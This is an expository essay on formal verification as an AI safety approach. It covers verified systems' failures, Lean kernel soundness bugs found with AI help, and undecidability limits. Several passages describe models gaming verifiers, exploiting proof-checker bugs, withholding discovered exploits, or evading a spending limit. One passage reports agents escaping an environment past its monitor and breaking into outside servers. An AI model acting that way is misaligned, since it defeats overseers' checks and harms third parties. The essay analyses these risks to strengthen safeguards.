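Writing a world model by hand takes experts a lot of time, so researchers would like AI systems to do it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. When an agent meets unfamiliar surroundings, a language model proposes a formal specification and writes a small program that serves as the world model. A conventional verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, and the language model revises its work. The agent then acts, collects new observations and repeats the process.

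Delgrange's running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes tracking where the world model has enough data, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

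Suppose the worst possible language model describes a warehouse with no forklifts and writes a specification that forbids only collisions with walls. The verifier correctly reports that the plan meets the specification, because it compares two texts the language model wrote and checks neither against the actual warehouse. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model. That could make the problem worse by rewarding the model for describing a world where nothing bad can happen, since plans are easy to prove safe in such a world.

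The premise can still be independent of the language model if its justification comes from elsewhere. Engineers could test the proposed world model against sensor records that the language model cannot alter, or an expert could read it and notice that it omits the forklifts. The language model would then only propose the world model, much as someone might propose a certificate for others to check. Checking a world model is harder than checking a certificate, though, because no small program can confirm that a description of a warehouse is complete.

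Delgrange also describes a more cautious method called safe policy improvement. It keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new plan only if the plan is an improvement under all of them. The safety argument then assumes only that one of these models is right, which is much easier to believe than that a particular one is. But a larger set of models rules out more plans, and the models may still all leave out forklifts.

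### Dickson and Omohundro

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will soon write a world model good enough to cover the harms people fear most. He mainly criticised Dalrymple and colleagues' framework and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which proposed machines with proofs of safe physical behaviour, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make dangerous pathogens.

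Dickson's central example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating both for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion more complicated ones. The simulation would also need a starting state, and a Google team produced 1.4 petabytes of data when it mapped just one millionth of a human brain. Even if somebody had the proof, a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

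He also points out that engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that this gave no guarantee about the landing. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework paper, agreed with most of the specific difficulties and drew a different conclusion. He made three main replies:

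- Engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are feasible.
- Physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena, and each branch of engineering has models and design rules grounded in it.
- AI systems will soon make proofs cheap. He cited predictions that they would reach the level of a doctoral student at theorem proving by 2026.

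The machine-written mathematics of 2026 supports the last reply. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification, and a stronger theorem prover does not resolve that doubt.

The reply about physics is the weakest. Other participants in the discussion disputed whether anyone could derive even the freezing of water from fundamental theory without observing real water. Engineers mostly use approximations fitted to measurements, and these are reliable within the range of conditions measured. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a bank clerk also doesn't help predict whether the clerk will approve a transfer.

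Omohundro's reply about design is much stronger, because it changes the claim that needs proof. Proving that a synthesiser never makes anything harmful requires a model of the human body, whereas proving that it refuses every sequence on a fixed list requires only a model of the synthesiser. The second claim is the kind of boundary property that containment verification can handle. Omohundro said that his focus was infrastructure of this sort, including cryptographic keys and the hardware that AI runs on. The narrower claim gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list, so biologists must still decide what goes on it.

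One participant distinguished between protecting a program and protecting everything else from it. A developer can state formally that no input makes the program misbehave, but would need a description of every other server on the internet to state formally that the program never triggers an unknown flaw in one of them. Most of the harms in Dickson's list are to things outside the program.

### Whether the framework only moves the problem

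Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a more general objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in the field's portfolio, but someone who presents a proof relative to a world model still has to convince him that the world model matches reality closely enough. He thinks the framework therefore moves the problem instead of solving it, and he would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

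The best answer is that moving a problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve. The claim "this model will not lose our money" depends on billions of weights, so the firm must examine it again whenever the supplier updates the model. An auditor can check the claim "the bank acts only on orders from the payment program" by looking at a contract and some keys. A second auditor can dispute it, and it remains justified when the model changes. Threat modelling also needs a view of how the world works, and writing that view down as a world model lets others criticize it.

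This answer requires the world model to be simpler than the system we would otherwise have to study. For a bank account or a water tank, it usually is. To cover the effect of a chatbot's advice on its readers, the world model would have to describe the readers, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies.

### The change of course at ARIA

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a British programme that aimed to build a working version of the framework. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, backed it with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that release an output only after verifying it.

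The plan changed in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed the machine learning side. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have found no applicant worth funding.

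ARIA then dropped its second call for applications that control physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations were meant to offer a less risky alternative to general chat access, but AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Physical projects already under way, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to completion. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework paper, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

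Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building open-source tools that let many AI agents write software and prove it correct. The £18 million went to these tools, and physical systems remain a later ambition. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 4 September 2026 as the opening date of the current funding cycle. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, teams in this cycle must build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack the results.

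ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and the politics of gatekeepers, so its decision does not show that the framework's mathematics fails. But a planned test of the framework in the physical world will not happen on the original scale. Premises about the world are easier to justify in cybersecurity, because much of a program's surroundings is other software, which engineers can read. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself, because learned models will keep doing some jobs better than explicit programs.

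Ammann writes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must therefore audit with care. The programme assumes that AI agents can help greatly without people trusting them blindly, but she adds that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. That is a premise about learned models, and it affects how quickly people can write and review specifications even if every proof passes the checker.

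### Specifying harm

A specification could forbid particular events or forbid harm in general. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a standard definition of harm from philosophy, in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. The paper measures harm as the expected gain in a person's utility if the AI had made some default decision instead. Ammann's thesis mentions a similar specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

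Such definitions are precise once somebody has chosen the default, but that choice affects what counts as harm. A model that leaves an invoice unpaid until the supplier goes bankrupt has caused no harm if the default is doing nothing, but it has if the default is paying on time. The calculation also needs a world model to estimate what would have happened under the default.

In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design, people describe the harmful event in ordinary language instead of defining harm mathematically. The ideal Predictor spreads probability over several readings of that description, so that the guardrail can be cautious when the readings conflict. People make the normative choice, as Bengio and colleagues think they should. But a learned model interprets their words, so the premise that it interprets them correctly fails the substitution test.

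Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let $O$ be the truth about whether something is harmful, and $S$ the specification's verdict. The entropy $H(O)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about $O$ to begin with, and the mutual information $I(O;S)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young's theorem is that whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so that $H(O) > 0$,

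$$I(O;S) < H(O).$$

The condition $H(O) > 0$ is not enough to establish the strict inequality $I(O;S) < H(O)$. A coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a camera that records the result removes all of that uncertainty. Young derives the inequality from the data processing inequality and the premise that harm is external to the system. The data processing inequality only gives $I(O;S) \le H(O)$, so the strictness must come from the premise. The premise must then mean that every specification misses something about harm, which is nearly the conclusion. That is plausible for a concept like harm, as doctors and judges would probably confirm, but the mathematics adds little support for it.

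Even if every specification is incomplete, some may still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. Suppose that 10% of possible actions are harmful, and that a cautious specification forbids 20%, including all the harmful ones. It allows no harmful action, but it removes only about 57% of the uncertainty about harm because half of what it forbids is harmless. Another specification might sort every action correctly except for one in a million, which it wrongly allows. It removes more than 99.99% of the uncertainty, but the action it wrongly allows could be catastrophic. The dangerous specification therefore scores far better than the safe one on $I(O;S)/H(O)$, the ratio Young proposes as a measure of how well a system is aligned.

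Young's practical proposal, which does not rely on the theorem, is to use hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker responds only to current. Such limits are strongly independent of the model. People still have to decide how much force is too much, but that is a much smaller question than how to define harm.

### What the spending limit leaves undefined

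Even "never pays out more than £10,000 in a day" is imprecise, because it leaves open whether credits offset payments. As the earlier request for minus £5,000 showed, negative entries let payments exceed the limit while the program's record $s$ stays at or below 10,000. Refusing negative entries would prevent this, but the firm may want to accept them because suppliers sometimes issue credit notes. Suppose the model pays a supplier £10,000, enters a credit of £4,000, and pays another £4,000. The record is back at 10,000, but £14,000 has left the account.

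If $G$ is the gross amount paid and $C$ is the total of the credits entered so far, then

$$G = s + C \le 10{,}000 + C.$$

By repeating the credit and the payment, the model can make $G$ as large as it likes while the proof remains valid.

Whether this breaks the limit depends on what the firm meant. If it meant the gross amount, the specification is wrong, and the program should count only positive entries towards the limit. If it meant the net amount, the specification may be right, but the firm also needs the premise that suppliers honour their credit notes. A fraudster who issues worthless credit notes would make that premise false. A proof about the program cannot establish which amount the firm meant, and someone who reads only the theorem "$s \le 10{,}000$" may not notice the ambiguity.

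### Independent premises that are still weak

A premise can pass the substitution test and still be false, like the certificate from the auditor who overlooked an old account. Suppose the proof about the payment program has a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and the auditor's report has a one in 100 chance. Making the proof a thousand times more reliable would barely change the chance of an error in the overall argument, while a second audit could reduce it a great deal. A later section reports how often people have found errors in verified software, many of which were in the assumptions.

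A capable model can also unintentionally make a world premise less reliable. Suppose a world model wrongly rates one plan in 1,000 as safe. Someone who picks an approved plan at random has roughly a 0.1% chance of getting a bad one. A planner that picks the cheapest of 10,000 plans has about ten bad ones among its options, and these may well be the cheapest, since leaving out a precaution saves money. The better the planner searches, the more likely it is to pick a plan that the world model is wrong about. The warehouse shortcut shows the same effect, because the robot chooses the route where its data are sparse.

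The planner may also create conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose the firm has checked its statements for two years and found that the bank never pays an order twice, but the firm sent at most 50 orders a day in that time. The spending limit allows the model to send 10,000 orders of £1 in a minute, and the statements contain no evidence about what the bank's computers would do then. The auditor made no mistake, and the premise was true under the conditions the auditor examined.

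Fixed software can protect some premises from this. If the payment program also refuses more than 50 orders a day, the bank stays within the range the firm has checked, whatever the model does. Ammann's thesis includes a broader version, in which a monitor compares incoming observations with the world model and reports discrepancies. Both methods work only for quantities that somebody thought to measure. For example, the firm may have years of evidence that its staff question unusual payments, but all of it comes from a time when colleagues made the requests. If the staff stop asking questions because the model's explanations are convincing, the number of orders will still look normal.

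## Errors found in verified systems

A proof about the payment program can mislead the firm only if one of its premises is false, so it helps to know which premises have failed. Engineers have written a lot of software with machine-checked proofs, and others have tried hard to break it.

Kang and Kim's four conditions are useful for sorting the failures: the checker must be sound, the theory must be consistent, the definitions must be adequate, and the formal description must match the deployed system.

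The theory only has to be consistent for the safety claims it proves to be true, because a single finite run of the program can refute a false one. Suppose a theory proves that no sequence of requests takes the payment program's total past £10,000, but some sequence does. Running the program on that sequence is a finite calculation, and any theory that includes basic arithmetic can reproduce it as a proof. The theory therefore proves both the claim and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

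Errors have been found in the theories that proofs rely on. In 1972 the logician Jean-Yves Girard showed that the first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, a forerunner of the one Lean uses, was inconsistent. But many proofs rely on the same theory, whereas each deployment needs its own check that the description matches the system, and an attacker can search for a mismatch.

### Three verified distributed systems

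In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when some crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, and they ran the systems while another program duplicated and reordered messages and caused disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

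They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one |
| Tools that run the verifier | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |

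None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long.

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from a false assumption about the system's environment. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. In another case, code generated from a proved function ran out of memory after one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

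A bug in IronFleet's build tool made the verifier's results unreliable. The verifier printed a summary with the number of errors, then another message if the prover had crashed, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. After a crash, it therefore approved any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it came packaged with incompatible libraries.

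To test IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. In a payment system, the same omission could let the program pay an invoice twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they did not take the correctness property to require that each request be carried out only once. A user who expected that guarantee would still have been misled.

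Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. But they offer a good explanation for why the verified prototypes had no protocol bugs. A single programming mistake can break ordinary code, but it can break a proved property only if an error in the specification or the verifier hides it.

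### A compiler and an operating system

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. If it translates the payment program wrongly, a proof about the original code may not hold for the program that runs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs in the language C, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

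One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that reads the source program before the proved stages. In one, CompCert incorrectly compiled a comparison between −1 and a number that is always 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because a description of a processor omitted the limit on how large a number one instruction could hold. Another tool caught the oversized numbers before the code could run.

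CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the part of the compiler that reads programs. Yang and colleagues tested the next version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the middle stages, which CompCert's proof covers.

Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and again found no errors. But by the second run, the unverified compilers GCC and Clang had no errors either. By the zero-failure bound from the section on statistical guarantees, a million programs without an error show only that each compiler's error rate is at most about three in a million on programs of the kind tested. So the case for CompCert rests on its proof, which also applies to programs that the random generator would never produce.

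The firm might also rely on a verified operating system kernel. The kernel controls which parts of memory other programs can use, so it could stop the model's software from altering the payment program. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang (2017), in *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification*, report that it has 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof, which took 11 person-years.

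Klein and colleagues stated when they published the proof in 2009 that its assumptions included the correctness of the C compiler, some hand-written low-level code, the boot code and the hardware. Researchers later removed the compiler assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled instructions match the source code. The proof still assumes that the hardware is correct. The firm must also make sure that no device under the model's control can write directly to the kernel's memory, because the proof does not cover devices that bypass the kernel's protections.

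### Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier that ignores rounding can prove something false. Suppose that a network calculates

$$y = (x + 100{,}000{,}000) - 100{,}000{,}000.$$

In exact arithmetic, $y = x$, so a verifier can prove that $y = 3$ when $x = 3$. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds 100,000,003 down to 100,000,000, so it computes $y = 0$.

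In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can use floating-point errors against real verifiers. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier only just certified that no small change would alter the network's label. Then they searched within the certified range and found changes that did alter it. They also built a network whose weights led another verifier to certify a false claim.

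A verifier can avoid this by rounding every bound in the cautious direction. Its proof then depends on the assumption that this margin covers the deployed system's arithmetic, where adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Someone who receives weights from an untrusted source can't treat rounding errors as rare accidents, since the supplier may have chosen the weights to exploit them.

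### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, it can be made to accept any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Nobody reported such a bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history, but Lean 4's developers fixed a series of them in the summer of 2026.

| Release | Found by | Other safeguards |
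|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was not affected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator was fooled; an up-to-date copy of nanoda, an independent checker, was not |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models (three bugs) | Nanoda was fooled by one of the three |

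According to the 4.32.1 release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug that Hulin found, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The developers fixed the bug by adding a missing check on variables.

Kumar's bug came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's 4.32.2 notes, the bug worked even against comparator. According to the developers' account, which skybrian reproduces in part in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had failed to check some arguments that disappeared during one of its internal steps. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report. But the false proof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which did check those arguments but had an unrelated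 bug that the proof exploited. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

The release notes for Lean 4.33.1 describe how the developers fixed the three bugs that Selsam reported:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test misses some equal pairs. To save time, it had grouped together expressions that passed. If A matched B and B matched C, it accepted A and C as a match even when its own test would have said no. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier questions, and a crafted input used this to prove a contradiction. The kernel now remembers only the exact pairs it has tested.
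- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no", which skipped a safeguard. It now rejects the expression. (IronFleet's build tool had made a similar mistake when it treated a crashed prover as a success.)
- A counter that tracks how often a piece of memory is in use could overflow, which let the program reuse memory it still needed. The counter now stops at its maximum.

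Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, had already fixed another flaw that could get past comparator. From 4.33.1, Lean also requires a newer version of the library it uses for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to wrong results. Soon afterwards, the security firm Trail of Bits reported another flaw, in a text-splitting function outside the kernel, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

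These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs that mathematicians wrote in good faith. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. A learned model is such a source, so the premise "The kernel has worked well for years" fails the substitution test if the evidence comes from honest users, because the worst model would search for inputs that honest users never write. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

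AI systems can search other parts of a trusted base in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that had one route out that its monitor did not cover, then broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment but not proved it secure. Kang and Kim argue that even a proof would not have prevented the escape if the proof's description of the environment had missed the same route.

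### How much the record supports

A proved property can fail only through its trusted base, so it is unsurprising that all the failures were there. The useful finding is that the premises held well enough for months of searching to find no protocol bugs, and for six years of processor time to find no wrong code from CompCert's proved stages. Ordinary software of the same kinds did have such bugs.

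The evidence about where the false premises lie is less complete, because Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications and may have missed bugs in operating systems or hardware. A smaller case fits the same pattern, though. A commenter in a discussion posted by bumbledraven (2026) quotes someone who tested a verified Lean program and found two bugs. One came from a missing specification, and the other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

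Most of this record also predates capable AI attackers. It shows how often people found false premises with the time and tools they had, and a model that can search with little effort may find ones they missed. Developers can run the same search before release, as OpenAI's reports to Lean's developers show. But an attacker needs only one serious error, so developers have to find and fix all of them.

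### Remedies and what they assume

A small proof-checking kernel is easier for people to read, but readers can still miss subtle mistakes, as they did with Lean's equality test. The surrounding software also remains part of the trusted base. The overflowing counter was in code that the kernel depends on, so reading the kernel's rules would not have revealed it.

**Independent checkers.** If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a million faulty proofs, and their errors are unrelated, then about one in a trillion accidentally faulty proofs will get past both. But a model that searches for faulty proofs can aim for those that both checkers accept, so the risk depends on whether any exist. The supposed Collatz disproof was one, even though the two bugs behind it were unrelated. Checkers may also share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer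 had copied that part of the design.

A second checker still makes an attack harder, because a false proof has to satisfy both programs. Users have to keep both up to date, since nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug when the false proof appeared.

**Verified checkers.** Engineers can also prove that a checker accepts only genuine proofs. The developers of Candle, a proof assistant published in 2022, did this down to the machine code. Their proof relies on another proof assistant, on the consistency of a stronger theory and on a description of the processor. A bug in the other proof assistant could make the proof about Candle wrong, but an attacker would benefit only if Candle also had a bug that the faulty proof had hidden.

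**Tests of the trusted base.** None of these remedies would have repaired IronFleet's specification or Verdi's connecting code. For problems like these, Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking the program to check that verification fails, and separately testing whether the connecting code behaves as the proof assumes. Their tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built the tools after finding those bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the tools would catch in another system.

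## What undecidability and cryptography rule out

Verified systems have mostly failed through ordinary mistakes that could be repaired once found, but other limits are permanent. Theorems from the 1930s onwards show that no program can answer certain questions about all programs. Newer results in cryptography show that a supplier can hide a flaw in some networks where no practical inspection will find it. Several recent papers go further and conclude that nobody can certify advanced AI as safe. Whether that conclusion follows depends largely on the definitions the papers add to the theorems.

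### Why no procedure can sort all programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program $H$ could. We could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own text, stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever", and runs forever if $H$ outputs "stops". $H$ is wrong about $D$ either way, so no such $H$ exists.

The same problem arises for safety. Suppose the firm had a procedure that sorted every program correctly into safe and unsafe, where an unsafe program is one that can pay out more than £10,000 in a day. Let $Q$ be a program that immediately pays out £20,000. For any program $e$, an engineer can write a new program $P_e$ with two steps:

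1. Simulate $e$, without passing any of its payments to the bank.
2. If the simulation stops, run $Q$.

If $e$ stops, $P_e$ goes on to break the limit. If $e$ runs forever, $P_e$ never reaches $Q$ and pays nothing. So $P_e$ is unsafe exactly when $e$ stops, and the firm could find out whether $e$ stops by using its sorting procedure on $P_e$. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the sorting procedure cannot exist. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

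Kang and Kim give two conditions that the reduction needs. At least one program $Q$ must break the rule, and simulating another program before running $Q$ must neither break the rule nor stop $Q$ from breaking it. The rule "pay nothing in the first 1,000 steps" fails the second condition, because the simulation could delay $Q$'s payment past step 1,000. A checker can decide whether any program obeys this rule by running it for 1,000 steps on every input it could read in that time.

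Henry Rice proved a more general theorem in 1953. No procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property if that property depends only on which output the program gives for each input, and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to decide.

### Finding an exploit and excluding one

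An exploit is an input that makes a program do something it must never do. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that the program $P$, run on the input $x$, breaks the rule within $s$ steps. A computer can check this for any particular $P$, $x$ and $s$ by running the program. An attacker wants the claim on the left to be true, and a defender wants the one on the right:

$$\exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

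One successful attack proves that an exploit exists, but no finite number of passed tests proves that none exists, because each test shows only that one input is harmless for a certain number of steps, and infinitely many inputs remain untested. Logicians call the claim that an exploit exists $\Sigma_1$ and the claim that none exists $\Pi_1$.

Kang and Kim prove that a search that finds no exploit cannot, in general, show that a program has none, even if the search uses a model trained on every known exploit. A search that checks each candidate exploit and stops after some budget, even a budget that depends on the program under attack, returns "none found" for infinitely many programs that have an exploit.

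Suppose the search missed exploits in only finitely many programs. Then the search and a table of those programs could together sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe, which is impossible. The search must therefore miss exploits in infinitely many programs. This proof doesn't depend on how the search chooses its candidates, so it applies equally to a program that tries every input in order and to a model far more capable than any person. The model finds more exploits for the same budget, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

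Kang and Kim count a claim as assured only if somebody has a proof of it, which leaves out statistical support. A model's failure to find an exploit can still be evidence. If the model has found exploits in most comparable programs and finds none in this one, the firm has some reason to think this one is safe. That reason fails the substitution test, though, because the worst model would not report an exploit it had found.

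### What the theorems leave possible

Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides whether each program is safe, but it allows proofs about particular programs. The firm has already used an invariant to prove the payment program safe. Engineers can automate such proofs if they let the verifier stop without an answer. A verifier that accepts a program only when it finds a proof never accepts an unsafe one, but it rejects some safe ones. Some safe programs must lack a proof in any given theory, because otherwise a computer could sort all programs into safe and unsafe by searching for an exploit and a safety proof at the same time.

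This is a minor problem if the firm writes its own software. Nobody needs to deploy $P_e$, whose safety depends on an unrelated calculation. If a programmer cannot prove that one version of the payment program obeys the limit, she can write a simpler one. Kang and Kim likewise recommend building a system so that it has a proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

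A real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so a check of every state would eventually end, and Turing's theorem does not strictly apply. Kang and Kim reply that real machines have billions of bits, so nobody could finish the check. The difference between an undecidable problem and one that takes too long to compute still matters for learned models. One pass through a typical neural network ends after a fixed number of operations, so proofs about its weights are hard because they take so much computation, which better methods can sometimes reduce. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes much closer to the situation in Turing's theorem.

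With a monitor, the firm doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's program, but it still needs the premise, familiar from containment verification, that every route to the bank passes through the monitor. Engineers can check this premise directly if they can list all the routes. Otherwise, they again face a claim about infinitely many cases.

### Complexity and compliance

Hasan's argument for attaching a proof to every AI decision relies on the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

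Hasan shows that, for any sound proof system and every large enough $n$, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the $x$ in it. This program needs only the rules of the proof system and $n$, so its length is a constant plus about $\log n$. For large $n$ that is less than $n$, which contradicts $K(x) > n$.

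The contradiction depends only on the claim about complexity, not on compliance. Yet Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. A critic would reject the unstated premise that certifying a complex case requires proving that it is complex. For example, half of all strings comply with the policy "the first bit is 0", including extremely complex ones, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A verifier can certify all of them by reading a single bit.

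The conclusion is true for some policies. If each case is a program and the policy requires that the program never exceed the spending limit, some compliant cases have no proof of compliance. This follows from Turing's theorem without the complexity argument.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that change their own code through an update rule, which turns each program into its successor. The paper proves that, for a broad class of update rules, no procedure can determine for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

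The theorem does not support this conclusion, even in the paper's own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. The update produces a program that gives an output for at most one input, so it always makes a safe program unsafe. Anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict this without calculation. The only undecidable part is whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with.

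Other update rules do make it undecidable whether a safe program will stay safe. If a program's harmless output is the text of its successor, then predicting whether the successor will be safe is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe. But a certificate need not cover updates this unrestricted. If a fixed checker installs a new version of the payment program only when it comes with a proof that it obeys the limit, then every later version will obey the limit, even if the software keeps changing forever.

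Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if designers restrict the permitted updates, but treats the restriction as a loss of generality. By this definition, a general system is one that is free to rewrite itself in any way. The word more commonly describes a system that can do many kinds of task, and such a system could remain general while a checker vetted changes to its payment software.

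The paper also argues that adding supervisors doesn't help, because anything able to audit a general system must be general too, and so must the auditor's auditor. But a small checker can confirm a proof about a far more complicated program, as in proof-carrying code. A further theorem shows that if an inspector sees a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, the system can pass every inspection and still break the rules on other inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't affect a proof by invariant, which uses the program's code.

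### Safe, trusted and as capable as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

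In the simplest version of the proof, $A$ is a system that judges whether programs stop, and $G$ is a program that runs $A$ on $G$'s own text. If $A$ answers "stops", $G$ runs forever. If $A$ gives any other answer, $G$ stops. A safe $A$ cannot answer "stops", because that would make the answer false. So if $A$ is safe, $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can therefore prove that $G$ stops, but $A$ itself cannot answer "stops".

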